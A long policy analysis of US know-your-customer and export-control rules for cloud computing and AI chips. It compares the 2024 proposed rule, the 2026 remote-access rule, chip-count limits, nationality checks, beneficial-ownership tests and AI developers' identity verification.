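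The newer Nvidia B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000 and the limit is 333 chips. As chips improve, fewer of them fit under the limit, but the total computing power allowed stays the same.

At $2.50 an hour each, 760 H100s cost $45,600 a day, or about $17 million a year. That is a lot of money for a start-up, but 760 chips is less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster used as an example earlier.

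The 2026 rule bases its limit on the number of chips available to a customer at once, whereas Egan and Heim would count the operations the customer performs over a whole project. A data center can count chips on the first day, which solves the timing problem. But a customer can still do a lot of computing below the limit by running fewer chips for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, on a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out and is well behind it now, so the limit looks like a reasonable way to keep customers from the very largest training runs, though it won't keep them from training useful models.

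The limit also applies across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under it by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected so that they share work and copy data as if they were one. Purely digital links count. Large cloud companies build their data centers in connected groups, so it may be difficult for them to say where one linked group ends. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing for Chinese-parented customers separate from the rest. It also says companies should send comments on the limit and the method of adding up sites.

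It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing for "an entity" with a parent in these countries, and in another to computing for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, each is far below the limit, but their combined 1,000 chips exceed it. The operator could ignore small customers if the limit applies to each one, but if it applies to the total, the operator would have to find out where enough of them have their headquarters to be sure of that total. A cautious operator will use the combined total until the bureau clarifies the point. A data center with fewer than 760 H100s in all, and no links to others, is safe on either reading without checking any customers.

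The bureau now has to explain a rule that, according to its announcement, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This may be why the rule leaves some points unresolved.

### Data centers inside the United States

The new license requirement doesn't cover data centers in the United States, although the bureau writes that it applies to data centers "wherever located" and Stan reports that suppliers need a license for any data center, anywhere. The requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip that a US data center buys and keeps goes through none of these, no matter who rents it.

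"Wherever located" therefore means that no foreign country is exempt, not even a close ally. This reading fits the bureau's summary, which refers to "overseas data centers", and its announcement, which refers to data centers "in third countries". It is still unclear whether chips in an American data center linked to a foreign one would count toward the foreign site's total.

A Chinese company that can no longer rent 2,000 chips in Malaysia unless the provider holds a license may still rent them in Virginia. Sanctions law applies there, as do some narrower export rules, such as those on support for foreign military intelligence. But no rule in force requires the American provider to identify the customer's parent company because of the amount of computing the customer rents. The government may be less worried about this case because it can subpoena an American provider or order it to stop.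 However, it first has to learn that the customer exists, and helping it do so was one purpose of the 2024 proposal.

### Buyers in China who rent out chips

A rule published on January 15, 2026 contains explicit KYC conditions that apply to Chinese data centers (Federal Register, 2026). Under the rule, the bureau considers some chip exports to China and Macau case by case, where it previously presumed denial. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same computing speed as the H100, but the B200 does not.

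An exporter who wants this treatment has to describe the buyer's KYC procedures, which are supposed to keep military, weapons-related and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer intends to rent out the chips as IaaS, the exporter must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. There is no minimum size, so a Chinese cloud company with 3,000 Chinese customers for these chips would have to name all of them to the US government through its American supplier.

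The conditions also cover what customers make. The exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to any user not disclosed in the application, unless the bureau agrees.

On paper this goes beyond anything in the 2024 proposed rule, but its verification is weak. The introduction to the rule calls for "rigorous" procedures, while the binding part requires a description of them and sets no standard for checking an identity or an owner. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it sees fit, but it's hard to see how US officials would inspect a Chinese company's customer files. The bureau also expected 100 more license applications a year and only 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to compile and check a list of remote users, so the estimate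 probably covers only filling in the form.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to sensitive items when foreign use of them could seriously harm US security. The department could control that access even if nothing was shipped. It could therefore cover foreign customers of a data center in Virginia as easily as those of one in Malaysia, which the 2026 rule can't do.

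The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. To become law, it also needs to pass the Senate and be signed by the president, and nothing in the November rule suggests that this has happened. The rule still works entirely through exports and transfers of chips, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the 2009 position as narrowed rather than replaced. The bill is probably still waiting in the Senate. If so, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

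The act would give the Commerce Department authority but leave it to decide which customers providers should check. The department would face the same choice of whether to select them by nationality, computing use or parent company.

### Three customers compared

Three example customers make the plans easier to compare. The first is a hobbyist in Portugal who rents one small server from an American provider to host a game for friends. The second is a German university that pays an American provider $360,000 to rent 200 H100s for a month to train a climate model. The third is an AI company in Singapore with a Chinese parent company. It rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian company to train a language model.

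| Customer | Microsoft's blueprint | Computing threshold | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one server | No | No | Yes | No |
| German university, 200 chips | Only if the use is sensitive | Almost certainly not | Yes | No |
| Chinese-owned AI company, 2,000 chips in Malaysia | Probably, if Malaysia adopted the plan | Perhaps, if Malaysia joined the scheme | No | Yes |

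Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would have had to verify the identity of even a hobbyist who pays it perhaps $60 a year. Even a $2 check would take a noticeable part of the profit from that customer. That expense might be worth it for stopping hackers, but not for finding AI developers.

The university would perform around 2 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of full speed. That is less than a hundredth of the 10,000-chip run, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many laboratories and ordinary companies. The size of the university's run makes no difference under the 2026 rule, because the university has no parent in the listed countries. A university in Shanghai that rented 200 chips in Malaysia would be below the limit by itself, but its chips might count toward the data center's total.

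The Chinese-owned company is the customer that US officials most want to find, but the 2024 proposal would not have covered it in Malaysia because the provider isn't American. The 2026 rule does cover it there, since it is at nearly three times the limit. If the company moved the same contract to an American provider in Virginia, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify it, but the 2026 rule would not apply. The two rules would cover both places only if Commerce revived the 2024 proposal.

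## Collecting a customer's details and verifying them

The 2024 proposed rule would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, so they would first have had to work out which customers were foreign. That step causes most of the difficulty with the identity duties. Collecting the details is easier, because large providers already have nearly all of them.

### The six details

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a minimum list of six customer details. The table's rating for each is based on the sign-up practices of AWS, Microsoft and Google. Smaller providers may collect less.

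| Detail | Collecting it | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Routine | Selective, beyond a match with the card |
| Address | Routine for billing, new for places of use | Selective, beyond a match with the card |
| Means and source of payment | Routine | Routine for cards |
| Email address | Routine | Routine |
| Telephone number | Routine | Routine |
| Internet (IP) addresses used | Probably routine in security logs, new as part of a customer's identity file | New |

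The proposed duties would require a business to give every name under which it has traded, and customers to state where they will use the service from. None of the three companies lists the location of use among its sign-up requirements. This information could be useful because a provider can compare it with the addresses from which the customer later connects.

For the "source" of payment, the proposed text lists only identifiers, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet address. A bank that asks about the source of funds, by contrast, wants to know how the customer got the money. A company with a hidden foreign backer could therefore answer truthfully by giving its own bank account number.

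Along with IP addresses, the provider would record the date and time of each login or administrative action. The text lists this among the details to obtain before the account opens, when the only address available is the one the customer is signing up from. The logging is presumably meant to continue after that, since the text links it to "ongoing verification".

US banks must also collect a date of birth and an identification number from each individual, and neither is on the cloud list. Commerce left out national identification numbers because public comments persuaded it that verifying them would be "unduly burdensome" and unnecessary. Verifying them would be a burden, since many countries have no register that a foreign company can query, but it is less clear that the numbers are unnecessary. A father and son can share a name and an address, and India's quick phone check depends on a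 national identity number. Without a number or a birth date, a provider that wants to be sure of a customer's identity will more often have to look at a document, which usually shows both, so leaving them off the list protects customers less than it seems to.

### Collecting from everyone, verifying foreigners

According to the rule's explanatory preamble, providers would collect the six details from every prospective customer but verify identity only for foreign customers and foreign owners. An American who opened an account would only have to supply the details, unless they later added a foreign owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner.

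The binding text differs slightly from the preamble. It applies the six-item list only to foreign customers and foreign owners. For everyone else, the provider would choose which details to collect, as long as they were enough to determine who was a US person. This seems less demanding for Americans than the preamble, but the text also requires providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person.

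The text is also inconsistent about when an American's account is exempt from the remaining duties. Under one clause, the account is exempt if the provider "determines" that the customer and all the owners are US persons. Another requires the provider to verify this through the same procedures it uses for foreigners. A cautious company lawyer would follow the stricter clause, and the exemption would then save the provider very little.

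### What would count as verification

Each provider would write its own verification procedures, which could rely on documents, other evidence or both. If it used documents, it would have to say which ones it accepts and how it tests whether they are valid. The text doesn't define the other evidence, but in banking it usually means checking a customer's details against a credit bureau's files or a public database.

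The procedures would have to give the provider "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is also the standard for banks. A provider that followed sound procedures but was deceived by a good forgery would still have complied. The procedures would also vary with risk, so a provider could do less checking for a five-dollar server than for a thousand chips.

The proposal doesn't say how much verification a small account needs. In the preamble, Commerce asks whether to make providers run particular tests on everyone who signs up, such as checks of an email address or a payment method, which suggests it regarded those tests as a kind of verification. If a card match and a phone code were enough for a small account, the largest providers would already be close to complying, and the rule would mostly add paperwork. If Commerce expected a passport, most foreign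 customers who pay by card would face a new requirement. Only the stricter version would do much against hackers, who can already get through providers' current tests.

### When verification fails

The text requires verification before an account opens. It also requires the provider to set terms for using an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked the public whether to allow any access in the meantime, so it evidently hadn't decided. The answer matters on platforms that activate accounts within minutes, because a hacker who needs a server for one afternoon would, if given access, finish before a three-day review ended.

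Providers would also have to decide in advance when to refuse an account, when to close one, and how to help legitimate customers who fail the check or whose details someone else has used. The proposal sets no deadline for that help and creates no appeal to anyone outside the company. If a provider had 100,000 foreign sign-ups a month and its software wrongly rejected 2 percent of them, 2,000 legitimate customers would need help each month, and many would go to a competitor instead. The US company owner mentioned earlier, whose papers AWS kept rejecting without explanation, had little redress.

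### A US card and a Dutch relay

Suppose someone signs up with a card from an Ohio bank and a street address in Columbus that matches the card. The connection comes through a proxy server or other relay in the Netherlands. Under the proposal, citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they are, and so is anyone located in the United States. At least four people fit the evidence:

- an American in Columbus who uses a virtual private network for privacy (a US person);
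- a Dutch student in Columbus who does the same (a US person while in the country);
- an American on a business trip to Amsterdam (a US person);
- a foreigner abroad who is using the card and address of a cousin in Ohio (a foreign person).

The provider could start by asking the customer to turn off the relay, as Google already advises when a sign-up fails. A home connection in Columbus would then be decent evidence for the American or the student, but not proof, because some companies sell internet access through ordinary households.

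If a customer connects from an Amsterdam hotel, the provider can't rely on their location and needs evidence of US citizenship or permanent residence. A US passport would be enough if a selfie matches its photo, but an Ohio driver's license would not, because foreigners who live in Ohio can get one. Roughly half of Americans have no valid passport, although an American in Amsterdam presumably has one.

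When a provider is unsure whether a customer is American, it can treat the customer as foreign, collect the six details and verify the person's identity, for which a driver's license is good evidence. The identification duties don't forbid treating an American as a foreigner, and a foreigner whose identity checks out can have an account. It is often simpler to verify who someone is than to establish whether they are American, so a sensible provider would do this in every doubtful case.

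When the student flies home to Utrecht, they become a foreign person without changing anything on the account. The proposal calls for periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate but doesn't specify how often they should happen.

### Can a provider tell who is foreign?

In April 2024, the trade association CCIA, the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, and the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center objected to the rule because of this difficulty. Their combined argument is that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, including Americans, so the rule would harm privacy and go beyond a statute about foreign transactions.

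CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* makes the strongest case that everyone must be checked, calling verification of all customers the "only way" to sort them. Whether that is true depends on how many mistakes the government will accept. Suppose a million customers a year sign up with American cards and addresses, and 3 percent of them show some conflict, such as the Dutch relay. A provider that asks only those customers for documents will examine 30,000 people and leave 970,000 alone. That is arguably reasonable due diligence, but it misses a foreign hacker who uses a stolen American card and a relay in Ohio, the kind of customer the rule was written to catch.

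The premise is false if the rule requires only reasonable effort, and close to true if the rule is meant to stop careful hackers. The Commerce Department seems to have wanted to stop careful hackers while imposing only the light burden of a reasonable-effort rule. It also asked commenters whether the six customer details in its proposal would let providers tell foreign customers from others, and what else providers should collect if not.

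Anthropic, an AI developer, faced a real test of sorting customers by nationality on June 12, 2026, when it received a US export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

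According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, the only practical way to comply with the order on a shared cloud service was a shutdown for everyone. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

This is good evidence that a company which hasn't recorded its customers' nationality can't sort them by it in an evening, but weaker evidence about the 2024 proposal, under which Commerce expected to give providers about a year to comply. The directive was also harder to follow. It covered foreigners living in the United States, so a customer's being there didn't show that they were allowed access, and a wrong guess meant giving a forbidden person access to the model. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider in doubt could have verified the customer's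 identity and carried on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality. If many of them adopt such controls, more companies will hold citizenship data and sorting customers will become easier.

### What happens to Americans' data

The second premise is that checking every customer means collecting Americans' data. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argues that the rule would "inevitably" make every American hand over the same details as a foreigner. The preamble supports this reading, although the six-item list in the binding text applies only to foreigners. Large providers already hold most of the six details for billing, and copies of identity documents would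 be the more sensitive addition.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) points out that very few documents prove US-person status: a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. Providers would have to show inspectors that they had authenticated these documents, so many would keep copies. Those copies would expose customers, including journalists, dissidents and frequent business travelers. The organization asks the Commerce Department to say what evidence it would accept and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a customer's status.

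The Center for Democracy & Technology somewhat overstates the difficulty, because it describes a US person as a citizen or permanent resident and leaves out people who are merely in the country, for whom evidence of location would be enough. But its prediction about copies is plausible, because compliance departments like to keep proof, and the proposal imposed penalties for failing to comply without limiting what providers could keep about Americans.

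The same organization says foreigners would fare worse because providers would have to keep their records for two years after the account closed. It considers this disproportionate, since almost all of them have done nothing wrong, and says the stored records would attract the same hackers the rule was meant to deter. The Consumer Choice Center also warns of breaches and expects "thousands" of providers to hold such data. Commerce estimated between 25 and 1,837 companies, but it got the top figure by counting telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

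CCIA adds that the duties would clash with other privacy laws, including those of sixteen US states and the European Union's data protection regulation, under which companies should collect only the personal data they need. It also worries that foreign governments would demand the records or copy the rule to find dissidents. India's 2022 directions show that governments don't need an American example to impose such rules, but a new store of passport copies would give them more records to demand.

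Commerce partly answered these complaints. It said it had tried to respect privacy law, in that the information either isn't protected or falls under an exemption. Its proposed rule would let a provider keep a description of a document instead of a copy, even for foreign customers. Commerce also asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts that belong only to US persons. Requiring this would have addressed most of the complaint about Americans' documents.

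### Does the rule exceed its statute?

The proposal is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is about foreign threats and foreign property. CCIA argues that the act gives the president no power over transactions without a foreign connection. On this view, a provider that has to verify and keep an American's details to protect itself from penalties is being regulated for a purely domestic sale.

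The argument also assumes that a power over foreign transactions doesn't include finding out which transactions are foreign. Sanctions law makes this doubtful, because many US sanctions rest on the same statute, and companies screen American customers along with everyone else to find people on the sanctions list. But sanctions rules generally let companies decide how to screen, while the 2024 proposal directly requires diligence about people who claim to be American. A court could rule either way, and none has ruled on the proposal because Commerce never finalized it.

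CCIA also relies on the statute's exception for "informational materials". It says the proposal would indirectly regulate the flow of information across borders, since it covered services that carry web content, such as content delivery networks and proxies. This is a better argument against including those services than against the whole rule. It applies little to rented AI chips, and Commerce could have avoided most of the objection with a narrower definition.

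The Consumer Choice Center argues that making providers keep this information and notify law enforcement without a judge's order violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The argument is probably wrong about record-keeping, since the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records on their customers in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It is stronger against automatic reporting to the government, but providers would mostly have kept the identity files themselves.

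Police can already get a warrant for a customer's records, but the provider can hand over only what it has, which may be a false name. Although the Center for Democracy & Technology dislikes broad data collection, it finds no conflict between the record-keeping duties and the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on what providers may disclose about their customers. Its legal objection is to the training reports.

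### Identity checks at AI developers

Since 2025, AI developers have introduced checks much like the ones cloud companies called impractical, but for access to models rather than rented servers. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organizations would need a verified government ID to use some future models through its API. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025).

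OpenAI has since expanded the system, and its *API Organization Verification* now describes separate checks for businesses and individuals. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. It may also have to explain its activities or how it plans to use OpenAI's services. An individual photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organization. The 2024 proposal had no such limit, so someone could have used one genuine passport to open any number of cloud accounts.

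Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says it accepts original photo IDs from most countries. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold the images. This weakens the objection that American companies can't handle identity documents from all over the world, since they can hire a specialist to do it.

Both developers check selectively. OpenAI's strictest checks are for Daybreak, a program that gives approved security researchers fewer refusals on hacking-related requests. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity, while large companies can go through a separate OpenAI review. Researchers who want this access have much more reason to put up with the checks than someone renting a cheap server for a hobby website, so the developers' experience is little help in estimating how many ordinary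 cloud customers would give up if asked for a passport.

Failing a check is also less serious at OpenAI than it would have been under the proposal. A customer who isn't approved keeps their existing access, whereas a foreigner who failed a cloud provider's check might have got no account at all. The difference matters because the checks do go wrong. In a May 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, CHENCHAOHSUN blamed a failed verification on software that had read a document in the wrong language. They were told that OpenAI didn't support another attempt and that its support staff couldn't reset the process. OpenAI has also had to remove some people's Daybreak access and ask them to reapply because of an error in its own verification process.

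Anthropic gives people several attempts and then a help form. When it reviews an appeal, it can look at the records held by Persona, but this works only if someone keeps the images. For its separate age checks, Anthropic uses Yoti, which deletes the images as soon as it has checked the person's age and passes on only a pass or fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. This is close to the prompt destruction that the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted, and it shows that a company can check a document without keeping it, but it leaves nothing to review if the customer disputes the result. A cloud rule would have to choose between prompt deletion and keeping the images, or allow a short period for appeals before deletion.

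These checks don't solve the problem of telling Americans from foreigners. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driver's licenses, which show a person's name and face but don't establish citizenship. Anthropic was already checking some users' IDs when it received the June directive, but it still blocked all users.

### Verdict

Providers already routinely collect most of the listed details. Adding the places of use and a dated record of logins to each customer's identity file would be new, but neither looks expensive. Providers now verify only some customers' identities. Verifying every foreign customer's identity before the account opens would be new but feasible, and the privacy objection is mainly a reason to limit what providers keep. Reliably determining which customers are American would also be new, and providers have the most reason to resist this requirement.

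The distinction between American and foreign customers comes from the choice of statute. A false name is as much of a problem when an American gives it, and a provider could more easily verify everyone above a certain level of risk, regardless of nationality. Egan and Heim's computing threshold works this way, but it would probably need a new law from Congress because it covers Americans.

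## Finding out who owns or controls the customer

An identity check on a business shows that the company exists and that a real person opened its account. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese AI developer can pass that check with genuine documents. To find the developer, a provider has to look at who owns the company. US rules contain three ownership tests, which often give different results for the same customer.

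### Three tests

The 2024 proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have to collect the same details about each beneficial owner as about the customer, and verify the identity of any who are foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security derived this duty from Order 13984, which requires checks on foreign "persons" who obtain accounts and defines a person as an individual or an entity. This reasoning is a little weak, because a shareholder doesn't usually obtain the company's cloud account.

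The bureau asked the public what "substantial control" should mean. The phrase also appears in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a law on reporting company owners to the Treasury. Under the Treasury's rules for that law, every senior officer has substantial control, as does anyone who can appoint or remove one. If Commerce read the phrase the same way, a cloud customer would have to name its chief executive, finance chief and general counsel even if none of them owned shares, whereas a bank's customer has to name only one such person.

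Sanctions law applies to listed parties, whatever their nationality. The Treasury also treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50 percent of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. The same rule applies down a chain of companies. If a sanctioned person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the Treasury treats B as sanctioned because A is, even though the person's indirect share of B is only a quarter. Control alone generally doesn't make a company sanctioned, though the Treasury advises caution with companies that sanctioned parties control.

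In September 2025 Commerce adopted a similar test for the Entity List, the affiliates rule. According to the Federal Register, it extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more of them. Commerce suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, after a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026 the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless Commerce acts again.

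The two 50 percent tests affect cloud companies differently. Sanctions law covers services, so an American provider may not rent even a small server to a company that sanctioned parties half own. The Entity List restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip that stays where it is has not counted as an export. The affiliates rule would therefore mostly affect providers that ship equipment abroad. It would matter much more if the government followed Egan and Heim's suggestion and barred Entity List companies from renting computing above a threshold, because a listed company could otherwise rent through a subsidiary.

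The license requirement in the 2026 remote-access rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on the nationality of individual shareholders or whether anyone is on a list. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies. A data center therefore has to find out about a small Chinese shareholding even if it doesn't trigger the license requirement. This makes some sense, since several small shareholdings may belong to one parent.

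### One company with four investors

Suppose a Singapore company wants to rent 2,000 H100s. Three Chinese individuals each own 24 percent of it, and a Malaysian individual owns the remaining 28 percent.

Under the 2024 proposed rule, an American provider would have to identify the Malaysian owner. The Chinese investors together own 72 percent, but each is one percentage point short of the threshold, and the proposed definition applies to each individual separately. The provider would have to identify one of them only if that person had substantial control, for example through a right to choose the chief executive. Otherwise, the provider would correctly record the minority owner but might know nothing about the investors who own the majority.

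Under sanctions law, the owners' nationalities don't matter. The Treasury adds up the shares held by owners on its sanctions list, and the provider must refuse the company if the total is 50 percent or more. If none of the four owners is listed, the company passes. It also passes if two of the three Chinese investors are listed, because their combined share is 48 percent. If all three are listed, the total is 72 percent and the provider must refuse. Listed owners therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing a holding among themselves. The affiliates rule adds up shares in the same way but uses a different list.

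Under the 2026 remote-access rule, the company probably needs no license if the data center is abroad and serves no other customers of concern. Three unrelated individuals are not a parent company, so the Singapore company is at the top of its own group. The answer changes if the three hold their shares through one holding company in Shenzhen, which would own 72 percent and be the parent. It may also change if the Singapore company's managers work in Shenzhen and its Singapore office is only an address, since its headquarters would then arguably be in China.

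If the three investors were three separate Chinese companies, the answer would be less clear. None would have a majority, but together they could outvote the Malaysian shareholder. The bureau's summary of the rule gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. A careful data center operator would ask whether the three had agreed to vote together.

### A subsidiary of a listed company

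Now suppose the customer is a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a large listed internet company headquartered in Hangzhou. The parent's biggest individual shareholder has 6 percent. This customer is more typical of those buying large amounts of computing than the company with four investors, and the tests give very different results for it.

| Test | Four investors | Subsidiary of a widely held Chinese company |
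|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule | Finds the Malaysian, plus anyone with substantial control | Finds no shareholder, only people with substantial control |
| Sanctions law and affiliates rule | Restrictions apply if listed investors hold at least half | Restrictions apply if the parent is on the relevant list |
| 2026 remote-access rule | Probably no license, unless one Chinese company is behind the investors | License needed above the limit |

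Under the 2024 proposal's ownership test, the provider would record the names of an executive or two at the subsidiary and might leave out the parent company, because the definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals. The provider might well notice the parent anyway, but the test would not require it to record the parent's identity, which is the fact that matters most for AI oversight.

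The gap is wider when the subsidiary is American. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that two Californian companies that buy Nvidia's chips have Chinese parents. One of them changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. A company incorporated in California is a US person under Order 13984. If its Chinese parent is widely held, no foreign individual owns 25 percent of it. Unless a foreign executive counted as having substantial control, the 2024 rule would have let a provider treat such a company as entirely American and skip verification. The parent test catches such a company, although the 2026 rule doesn't apply to chips that stay in California.

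### What a bank takes on trust

Under a 2016 Treasury rule, the person who opens a company's bank account must give the bank the name, address, birth date and identification number of the person in charge and of anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company. Many banks collect these details on a standard form, on which the person opening the account certifies that the answers are complete as far as they know.

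The bank then verifies that each named individual is who they claim to be, usually with an identity document or a database, and a photocopy of the document is enough. Under the 2016 rule, the bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership, without verifying it, unless it knows something that would reasonably cast doubt on the answer. A company that leaves out a 40 percent owner will therefore often pass the check, provided the people it does name are real. Lying to a bank can be a crime, and a good part of the form's value is that it gives investigators a signed statement to start from.

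Banks may do more than required, and they generally do so for risky customers. A bank might lower the ownership threshold to 10 percent or request the shareholder register. Companies listed on the main US stock exchanges are exempt because their larger shareholders already have to make public filings.

The 2024 proposal would have put cloud companies in roughly the same position. Their procedures would have had to produce a reasonable belief about the true identity of each beneficial owner. That standard again concerns the people named, so it does not guarantee that the list of owners is complete.

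The Treasury now wants to adjust the bank rule, in a proposal separate from the one on anti-money-laundering programs. As WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, issued the proposal on November 17 with three changes:

- Banks would no longer have to collect owners' details again each time an existing customer opens another account. FinCEN already allows this by a temporary kind of relief, and the proposal would make it permanent.
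- The rule would confirm that banks may request information about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which many immigrants use, in place of a Social Security number.

Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The second and third changes concern people living in the United States and would do little to help a cloud company identify a customer's parent company in Hangzhou. The first is more useful because a large business may run hundreds of cloud accounts to keep projects and budgets apart, and collecting the same owners' details for each would make little sense. WilmerHale calls the change welcome for banks, saying that repeated collection annoys customers and adds little. Cloud rules would need the same exception from the start, along with a way for providers to learn about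 ownership changes between checks. Shares can be sold without any change to the cloud account, so the provider usually depends on the customer to report a new owner.

### Where a provider could look

A provider that wants to verify what a customer says about its owners needs an independent record, but hardly any exist for American companies. The Corporate Transparency Act originally required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The requirement still applies to foreign companies registered to do business in a US state, but they don't have to report American owners.

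The cut to the FinCEN register had a limited effect on cloud providers, because they could not have searched it without a change in the law. The register was never public, and the law opened it only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The cut did leave providers with fewer customers who had already worked out who their beneficial owners were. State registers are public, but they mostly confirm that a company exists. Delaware, where many companies incorporate, doesn't record shareholders.

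Records abroad are uneven:

- Britain publishes a free register of people with more than 25 percent of a company or significant control over it.
- Singapore sells records that name a private company's directors and shareholders. It also keeps a register of the people who ultimately control companies, but only public agencies can see it.
- China's company register shows shareholders, though foreigners sometimes have trouble reaching it.
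- Most European Union countries restricted their registers of beneficial owners after the EU's top court ruled against general public access in 2022.
- Offshore centers such as the British Virgin Islands show outsiders little about shareholders.

Commercial databases combine these sources and save a lot of searching, but they can't supply information that no register holds. One offshore company in a chain of owners is enough to hide everyone above it. Registers also record legal shareholders, so if a nominee holds shares for somebody else under a private agreement, the register lists only the nominee.

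Large corporate parents are much easier to find. A listed company must publish accounts that include its subsidiaries, and its annual report usually names the important ones. A provider could often confirm the Hangzhou parent in ten minutes from the parent's website.

### What providers do now

The large providers' published procedures don't ask a business to list its owners. Credit checks may still reveal a parent company, because commercial credit reports often name one. Sales staff also have a reason to learn which corporate group a customer belongs to, since a group that already buys from the provider may want a discount on its total spending. The provider therefore probably knows the parent company of most honest customers that negotiate large contracts, even though it didn't set out to check.

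Comparing customers' names with the sanctions list misses the unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies, as Microsoft's 2023 settlement showed. A provider can catch the known ones by buying data on companies that listed parties own. But a company with no listed owner passes this check even if its parent is one of the biggest AI developers in China.

In September 2025, without any law requiring it, Anthropic barred customers whose ownership puts them under the control of places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever the customers operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

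Anthropic's rule combines a percentage with a parent's location. Anthropic would turn away the Singapore subsidiary of the Hangzhou company immediately. The company with four investors is a harder case, because its Chinese owners are individuals and the percentage clause refers to companies. Anthropic would have to rely on the broader language about control. A joint venture that a Chinese and an American company own equally is also outside the percentage clause, because the Chinese share is exactly 50 percent, not more. The affiliates rule would cover that venture if the Chinese company were on the Entity List.

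Anthropic's announcement didn't explain how the company would establish who owns a customer, and a company can write such a clause into its terms and enforce it only when a case comes to light. The ban is good evidence that a commercial supplier can accept the lost sales, but it gives little evidence that suppliers can find hidden owners. Anthropic also sells access to models, so it has more control over how its customers use the service than a company that rents out bare servers.

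### Asking Americans about their owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the 21 comments it received in 2021 covers identity checks, costs, privacy and exemptions, but not owners. In 2024 the bureau asked for comments on the definition of a beneficial owner. The trade association CCIA mainly objected that a provider must check every customer to find the foreign ones, and this objection is stronger when applied to owners.

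An American address and card are some evidence that an individual customer is American, but almost no evidence of who owns a company. A software firm in Ohio with an Ohio bank account may have a Canadian founder who owns 30 percent of it, and its cloud provider has no reason to know. To apply the 2024 exemption for accounts that belong only to US persons, a provider would have to ask every American business who owns it, even a two-person web design firm.

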